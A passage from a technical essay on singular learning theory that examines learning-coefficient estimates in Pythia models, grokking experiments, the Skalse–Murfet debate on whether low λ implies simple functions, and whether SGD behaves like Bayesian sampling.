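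| Rounding with the range set by the largest weight | A cruder version of the main method | Rises, but with worse linear fits |
| Factorization | Replaces some weight matrices by products of smaller ones | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less; the 6.9-billion model levels off late in training |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Disturbs large weights more | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less |
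| Noise of equal size for all weights | Disturbs every weight alike | Mixed, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training |
| Pruning | Removes attention heads at random, then retrains briefly | Loss curves too uneven to define a critical value |

The factorization results give little information about the smallest models. Most of the weights in these models are in the input and output tables, which the method does not change, so the compressed model is always nearly as large as the original.

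Urdshals and colleagues say their formula for bits per weight predicts the linear relation. The formula gives the right direction, but not the right form or size. It makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, proportional to λ, whereas the fits relate n_q itself to the estimate of λ, although the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) equals 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, and a value of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion weights would give 0.00000007 bits per weight. Any scheme that distinguishes even two values needs one bit per weight.

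### What the Pythia estimates measure

Urdshals and colleagues list these low values among the serious problems with current practice. If λ were 500, the term λ log₂ n would be only about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, even with a trillion data points. The rest of what the model has learned would have to be in the constant term.

The sampler settings may explain why the estimates are so low. The recommended temperature made the estimates unstable, so Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. The ratio γ/(nβ) is 10, compared with 0.000014 in the largest linear networks. By the formula for quadratic losses, a direction with a second derivative of 10 contributes only half of its full amount to the estimate, and one with a second derivative of 0.1 contributes about one percent. The chains were also short, with 200 steps for the smaller models and 100 for those with at least a billion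 weights. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor.

A low nβ also lets the sampler move far from the minimum. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so at nβ = 30 an estimate of 100 means that the sampled settings have a loss 3.3 higher than the trained network's on average. If this is the loss per token in nats, as the paper's definitions imply, the typical probability of the correct next token is 28 times lower. The learning coefficient describes the limit of small tolerances, but a rise of 3.3 is more than six times the tolerance in the compression experiment. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature controls the resolution at which one views the loss landscape, but they say that nobody fully understands its effect yet.

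They therefore compare estimates only within one model over training, with the same settings, and assume that the temperature does not distort those comparisons. Comparing models of different sizes would be harder to justify, because the step size fell from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest.

Within one model, the main difficulty is that the estimated LLC and the critical n_q both rise during training. The estimate rises smoothly in all but the smallest models, and the critical n_q looks much the same plotted against the estimate or against the training step. Two rising quantities can easily fit a straight line when plotted against each other. For example, the square roots and logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 fit a line with an R² of 0.97, or 0.99 without the first number. A more demanding test would compare copies of a model at the same training step but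 with different LLC estimates, such as runs with different learning rates.

Curvature could also produce the correlation without any change in λ. If most directions have second derivatives well below 10, the estimate is roughly the total curvature divided by 20, and the loss from rounding also depends on the total curvature. Suppose the second derivatives in 10,000 such directions rise from 0.1 to 0.3 during training. The true λ stays at 5,000, but the estimate rises from about 50 to about 146, and the model needs about 1.7 times as many levels. However, n_q would then grow with the square root of the estimate. The quadratic approximation may also fail at the large disturbances in these experiments. Lau and colleagues note a similar connection, since closely related measures of flatness reduce to the total curvature when the disturbances are Gaussian.

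The Pythia results are still a useful check on the estimator. They show that it responds to a property that also makes large language models harder to compress, though it is less clear that this property is the learning coefficient.

### Independent tests

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the estimator on several families of small models. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, the theory gives λ = 100r − r²/2. The best-fitting curve for the estimates included the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², with both coefficients within about 15 percent of their theoretical values.

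The estimates matched the theory less well for polynomials. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, and the model is regular, so λ should be (k + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs lets different coefficients give the same function, but this is impossible because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A more likely explanation is that the high powers hardly affect the loss. With inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, raising the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by a mean square of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Some of the polynomials also had degrees near 1,000 but were fitted to only 500 data points, so their training loss was exactly flat in some directions.

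In this case the model is regular and λ is known, but the estimate misses many directions because they are too flat to detect with the available data. The same could easily happen in a language model.

Lakkapragada also fitted autoencoders, networks that pass their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The estimates grew in proportion to the number of independent directions in the data, with an R² of 0.998. The size of the estimates remains unconfirmed because no exact values exist for these networks.

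### Grokking

Grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes, offers a different kind of test. If the posterior favors the generalizing solution because of its lower free energy, changes in the estimated LLC should help explain when the network switches to that solution.

Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40 percent of the possible pairs for training. Grokking occurred in 168 of them. The hypothesis was that the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with chemical reaction rates, which depend exponentially on energy. The logarithm of the time fell as the measured change rose, but with a low R². Lakkapragada counts this as consistent with the hypothesis. As written, however, the hypothesis implies that the logarithm should rise with the change at any positive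 temperature, so even the direction of the effect is doubtful as support.

A second experiment followed 60 tiny networks that pass through several sudden drops in loss. The fitted line sloped upward with one method of detecting the drops and downward with another. Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. A weak relation would not be surprising in either case, since the rate of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

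*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measures the volume around minima. In modular arithmetic, long training greatly reduced this volume, and the network generalized when its weights entered a narrow valley. The paper suggests that the network finds large regions first because their volume makes them easier to find. But it treats the result as evidence against the idea that flat minima generalize better. The large reduction in volume did not appear on images of handwritten digits.

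A solution can have a low λ and still occupy a small volume at one tolerance, because the constant in the volume law can outweigh the exponent, as it did for the weight that stores a million bits. So the generalizing solution might have the lower λ even if an experiment measures a small volume around it. But λ would then not explain why training reaches that solution with the amounts of data these networks are trained on.

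In transformers, the estimated LLC often changes at the same time as known events in training, such as the appearance of a new internal structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers made most of these matches after training was over. Nobody has yet used the estimate to predict such an event.

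## Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Singular learning theory has attracted attention partly because it seems to explain why neural networks generalize, that is, why they do well on data outside their training set. The explanation has four premises:

1. Training a network by gradient descent gives roughly the same result as drawing its weights from the Bayesian posterior.
2. The posterior favors regions with a low learning coefficient λ.
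3. Weights in a region with a low λ compute a simple function.
4. Simple functions generalize.

Jesse Hoogland wrote in an early introduction to the theory that complex singularities mean fewer parameters, which mean simpler functions, which mean better generalization. Joar Skalse rejects this explanation in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), and Murfet replies at length in the comments.

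Skalse accepts that simple functions generalize, but only on the assumption that real problems resemble draws from Solomonoff's prior, so that short programs generate most of the data people care about. No theorem can establish this assumption about the world. It matters because a network's performance can depend on how simple the target is. The seven-input network of Mingard and colleagues did well on simple targets and poorly on very complex ones.

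### Unlimited data and the parameter-function map

Skalse first objects that the theorems describe the limit of unlimited data, where classical learning theory already explains generalization. That theory measures a family of yes-or-no classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The three-weight unit from the first section has a VC dimension of 3, because it can label three of its four inputs in all eight ways but can't do the same for all four. If the dimension is D, a learner that minimizes its training errors will probably come within ε of the family's best error rate after a number of examples proportional to D/ε². This holds for both regular and singular models.

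The puzzle concerns smaller samples. A network that could express every function of seven binary inputs would have a VC dimension of 128. The classical theorem would then give no useful guarantee for training on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, yet Mingard and colleagues' network generalized from that many. One commenter objected that classical bounds are much looser than the performance of real networks. Skalse replied that he considers the classical account adequate only when there is enough data that the learner's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the data equally well, no longer matters.

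His second complaint is about the source of that bias, which in a Bayesian learner is the prior over the weights together with the parameter-function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so Skalse concludes that they can't be used to distinguish models with a good bias from models with a bad one.

In a comment under the essay, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objects that the theory does not ignore the map, because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together. He is right about λ, and the law that the Bayesian prediction error exceeds its minimum by about λ/n does describe generalization. But one has to supply the map before calculating λ, and no theorem guarantees that the functions with low λ will be the ones people call simple, as the explanation requires.

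### A model that prefers x⁴ to a constant

Skalse illustrates the problem with a model that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse considers the constant 1 the best guess because it is the simplest. He argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient λ, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around the constant. A Bayesian learner with this model would therefore favor the complicated function.

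Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower λ. If the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, λ is 5/2 for all five functions. The loss near a solution then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficient θ₂θ₃ adds 1/2 to λ when its target is zero, because (θ₂θ₃)² is zero on the cross described in the section on degenerate minima, and it also adds 1/2 when its target is not zero. The same is true of the longer products.

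The difference appears in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, and in the constant factor of the volume law. If the parameters are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the model is roughly 180 times as likely to match x⁴ as the constant 1, to within 0.01 in every coefficient. Skalse is therefore right that the model has a bad bias, but this bias does not appear in λ.

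A smaller model illustrates his point using λ itself. Let f(x) = a³ + bx². For the target 1, the loss is quadratic in the errors of both parameters, and λ = 1. For the target x², the correct value of a is zero, and an error in a raises the loss only as a⁶, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The function x² therefore has a lower λ than the constant function 1. Murfet agreed that such models exist.

The example also shows why λ is hard to use for comparing functions. With one data point, the posterior depends on the volume of each set of solutions at a coarse tolerance, but λ describes that volume only at very fine tolerances. With unlimited data, at most one of the five polynomials still fits. When the model can represent the truth, every global minimum gives the same predictions on the inputs that occur, so in the limit λ affects only which way of computing those predictions the posterior favors. λ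 affects the choice between functions only at intermediate sample sizes, through the trade-off between loss and λ described earlier.

### What Murfet defends

Murfet's main reply is that λ was never meant to measure what Skalse expects it to measure. Kolmogorov complexity is the number of bits needed to write a program on the tape of a universal machine, whereas λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting within one particular model. Reducing the excess loss from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) shrinks the set of acceptable settings, and specifying the smaller set takes about λ/n more nats. A model can require less information for this refinement near x² than near a constant. Murfet adds that the overall size of a region affects only the constant term of the free energy, which can be large, as the weight that stores a million bits showed.

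Murfet also separates two questions about generalization. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can have a low test error at all, given how heavily the Bayesian information criterion would penalize it. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, provided that the large-n limit is appropriate, Bayesian prediction error resembles ordinary test error, and the technical condition of relatively finite variance holds. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. He says the theory is far from answering this because it lacks a deep account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or natural data from other data.

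Murfet does claim that the theory makes the second question more precise. Ordinary test error comes from a single setting of the weights, so the closest Bayesian quantity is the expected loss of one setting drawn from the posterior, which is called the Gibbs generalization error. It is approximately

L(w₀) + (λ + ν)/n,

where ν is the singular fluctuation. To explain the low test error of networks on natural data, one would then have to explain why the lowest attainable loss, λ and ν are all small there. Skalse agrees that this reduction is not trivial, though he expects more progress from studying the parameter-function map directly.

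By the end of the exchange, the two disagree mostly about emphasis. Skalse doesn't dispute Watanabe's theorems. He calls his own polynomial example pathological and thinks low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Murfet grants that some introductions to the theory led readers to think it had settled the question for neural networks, and he calls the criticism of those introductions fair. Both see more promise in using the theory to study phase transitions during learning, where a network moves abruptly from one kind of solution to another.

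### Why networks and not polynomials

Hoogland attributes any link between low λ and simplicity in networks to extra symmetries that exist only at certain parameter settings. The symmetries in the polynomial example, by contrast, are the same everywhere, since one can always double θ₂ and halve θ₃, whatever function the model computes. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. If two neighboring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears from the graph, and its hidden position can move along the line without changing the function, at least until it reaches the next kink. A function with fewer visible kinks allows more of this movement.

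The tanh networks in the section on extra width show the same effect, since at a given width, λ is lower for targets that need fewer units. But wide linear networks have the same λ for targets of every rank, so the connection doesn't hold even for all neural networks. Skalse similarly replies to Hoogland that simpler functions probably do have more local degeneracies in neural networks, but that this depends on the architecture, and that one can construct a model in which they don't.

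Skalse prefers an explanation without λ. In his account, randomly chosen weights compute a function f with probability on the order of 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and gradient descent is roughly like sampling at random from the weights that fit the data, so training is likely to produce a simple function. He says the argument from singular learning theory works only if one assumes that the map from weights to functions already favors simple functions, and that this assumption makes λ unnecessary.

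A commenter on his post found a gap in this account too. By an argument similar to Levin's coding theorem, a function's share of the parameter space is at most about 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor that depends on the architecture. A complex function therefore can't have a large share in any simply described model, including a polynomial one, but a simple function can still have a very small share, as the constant function does in Skalse's example. Closing the gap requires showing that networks give very small shares to fewer useful simple functions than polynomials do, which doesn't follow from λ or the general bound.

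### How much data the limit requires

Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the large-n limit is relevant. In small experiments on toy models, he and his colleagues found that the free energy formula worked better at low n than they expected. He says in the AXRP interview that the constant term was not negligible at those sample sizes, and that it is still an open question whether the limit is informative for large language models.

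Skalse doubts that a low learning coefficient means a simple function, partly because ReLU networks have kinks. He compares a smooth loss with min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on both axes but rises linearly away from them. On the unit square, about 55 percent of the points where the smooth loss x²y² is below 10⁻⁸ have both coordinates below 0.1. This share slowly approaches 100 percent as the threshold shrinks, so the most singular point, the origin, eventually dominates. For min(|x|, |y|), the share stays near 10 percent at every small threshold, so the origin does not dominate.

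*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a related problem for smooth networks. Its example network has one input, 128 tanh units and no biases, so it has 256 weights, and the target is the zero function. One can write the network's output as a sum of standard polynomials of increasing degree k, whose squared coefficients shrink roughly exponentially in √k. With n data points, a term whose squared coefficient is well below 1/n makes no practical difference. The number of terms that matter therefore grows only like (log n)², and this number limits the measurable value of λ. In the post's experiment, the measured value grew roughly like (log n)².

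The post takes the true λ to be 64, half the number of outgoing weights that must be zero, and concludes that this limit would appear only at astronomically large sample sizes. That value looks too high, because Kurumadani's formula for silent tanh units gives at most about 5.7. With a limit that low, the conclusion about sample sizes no longer follows. The experiment still suggests that the measured exponent can change substantially with n, so a single λ may not describe the network over that range. The post accepts estimates of λ as a measure of degeneracy at a chosen scale, but not as evidence about a particular singularity.

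### Gradient descent as a sampler

The remaining premise is that training resembles Bayesian sampling. Skalse, though the critic, considers gradient descent similar enough to sampling that the difference is not a serious objection, while Murfet, the defender, thinks the gap is larger and does not expect a solution soon.

The correspondence is exact for one idealized algorithm. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives it for a two-layer network trained with the gradient on all the training data, weight decay, and added Gaussian noise at temperature T. In the long run, the weights follow a Bayesian posterior with a data noise variance of T/2 and a prior variance of T divided by the weight decay strength. Raising T therefore weakens the influence of the data and widens the prior.

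Ordinary training adds no such noise, and removing it changes the result. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that it can matter whether the noise goes to zero before or after the training time goes to infinity. If the noise goes to zero first, the network follows the gradient into whichever valley it started above and stays there. If the training time goes to infinity first, the network visits every valley, and the posterior determines how much weight each one gets. This can take extremely long, because the time to cross a barrier of height h grows roughly as e^(h/T). A barrier of height 20T takes about 500 million times as long to cross as one of negligible height.

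Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because each step uses a random batch of examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives conditions under which SGD formally becomes a sampler, at a temperature that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. The batches must be small compared with the dataset, and the covariance of the gradient noise must change slowly across weight space. Both conditions can fail in practice. For instance, where the network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears even though it is present at nearby weights.

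Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. Even with deliberately added noise, they say, convergence would take unrealistically long. SGD's distribution also differs from the posterior at small scales, as they show in a toy model. This difference matters especially for λ, which describes how volume shrinks at small scales.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer the most direct attempt to include λ in a theory of SGD. Previous theory connecting SGD with the posterior assumed quadratic minima, which networks generally lack. Hennick and De Baerdemacker observed that late in training the weights drift more slowly than in ordinary random motion, where the distance from the start grows as the square root of time. They model the drift as diffusion through a porous material, in which obstacles slow movement. Near a critical point,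 the distance grows as t^(1/w), with

w = 2λ/d_s,

where the spectral dimension d_s measures how quickly the process reaches new settings. If w is 4, doubling the distance takes 16 times as many steps, instead of 4 times as many in ordinary random motion.

They derive from this model that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power that depends on λ and on how freely the weights can move. Their experiments on several models and datasets support this. The derivation assumes large batches, a diffusion rate that is the same in every direction, and a λ that is roughly constant within the region. The last assumption limits the result's use here, because the argument about generalization requires SGD to select between regions with different λ, and the result describes only its behavior within one region.

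Murfet makes a similar distinction in the AXRP interview. If two solutions are far apart, the path of training over the whole loss landscape determines which one the network reaches, and the posterior may be a poor guide. If they are alternative next steps from the same place, comparing their losses and local learning coefficients gives a testable prediction. In his group's toy model, SGD's behavior agreed with the posterior. He also thinks estimates of λ may be useful for studying training even if nobody proves that SGD samples from the posterior, because they directly measure how the loss responds to changes in the weights.

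Another reader of Skalse's post cited modular addition as evidence for a large gap, since networks that could generalize on this task sometimes memorize instead. Skalse replied that sampling from the posterior would also sometimes produce memorizing networks, because they have some posterior weight. Settling this would require comparing how often training produces memorizing networks with their total posterior weight.

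Vaintrob expects the order of learning to differ as well. A sampler whose tolerance gradually tightens should first learn the mechanisms that reduce the loss most per bit of complexity. Gradient descent is consistently biased toward small mechanisms, and their efficiency matters less. Suppose one mechanism takes 10 bits and reduces the log loss by 1 unit, while another takes 100 bits and reduces it by 30. The sampler would learn the larger one first, because it reduces the loss by 0.3 units per bit rather than 0.1, but gradient descent might well start with the smaller one.

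### Parity

Vaintrob considers Solomonoff-style complexity a reasonable first approximation to the bias of neural networks, but he says it has problems with learning parity. The task is to determine whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset of the input are 1. Parity has a short description. With 50 input bits, specifying the subset takes 50 bits, and a circuit needs at most 49 gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

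A Bayesian learner that gives equal prior weight to all 2⁵⁰ subsets would find the right one within about 60 examples. A wrong subset gives the correct answer on a random input with probability 1/2, so it fits all 60 examples with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. The expected number of wrong subsets that fit them all is therefore about 2⁵⁰/2⁶⁰, or roughly 0.001.

Gradient descent learns almost nothing from the same data, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the answers are written as +1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the hidden subset affects the gradient for a given weight only through the correlation between its parity and the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Over all 2⁵⁰ subsets, the squares of these correlations sum to the mean square of the derivative. For a typical subset, the useful part of the gradient is therefore smaller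 than the derivative's typical size by a factor of 2²⁵, about 34 million. With a batch of 1,000 examples, the random error in the gradient is about a million times larger than the useful part. The two become comparable only when the gradient is averaged over roughly 10¹⁵ examples.

A low-loss region for parity can thus exist, with enough volume for a Bayesian sampler to favor it, even though gradients provide almost no information about where it is. The global λ accounts for that region whether or not training can reach it. Vaintrob suggests that the local learning coefficient partly solves this problem. A distant parity solution does not affect the local coefficient, which can help compare alternatives near the weights that training has found. However, it doesn't show whether gradient descent would ever reach the parity solution.
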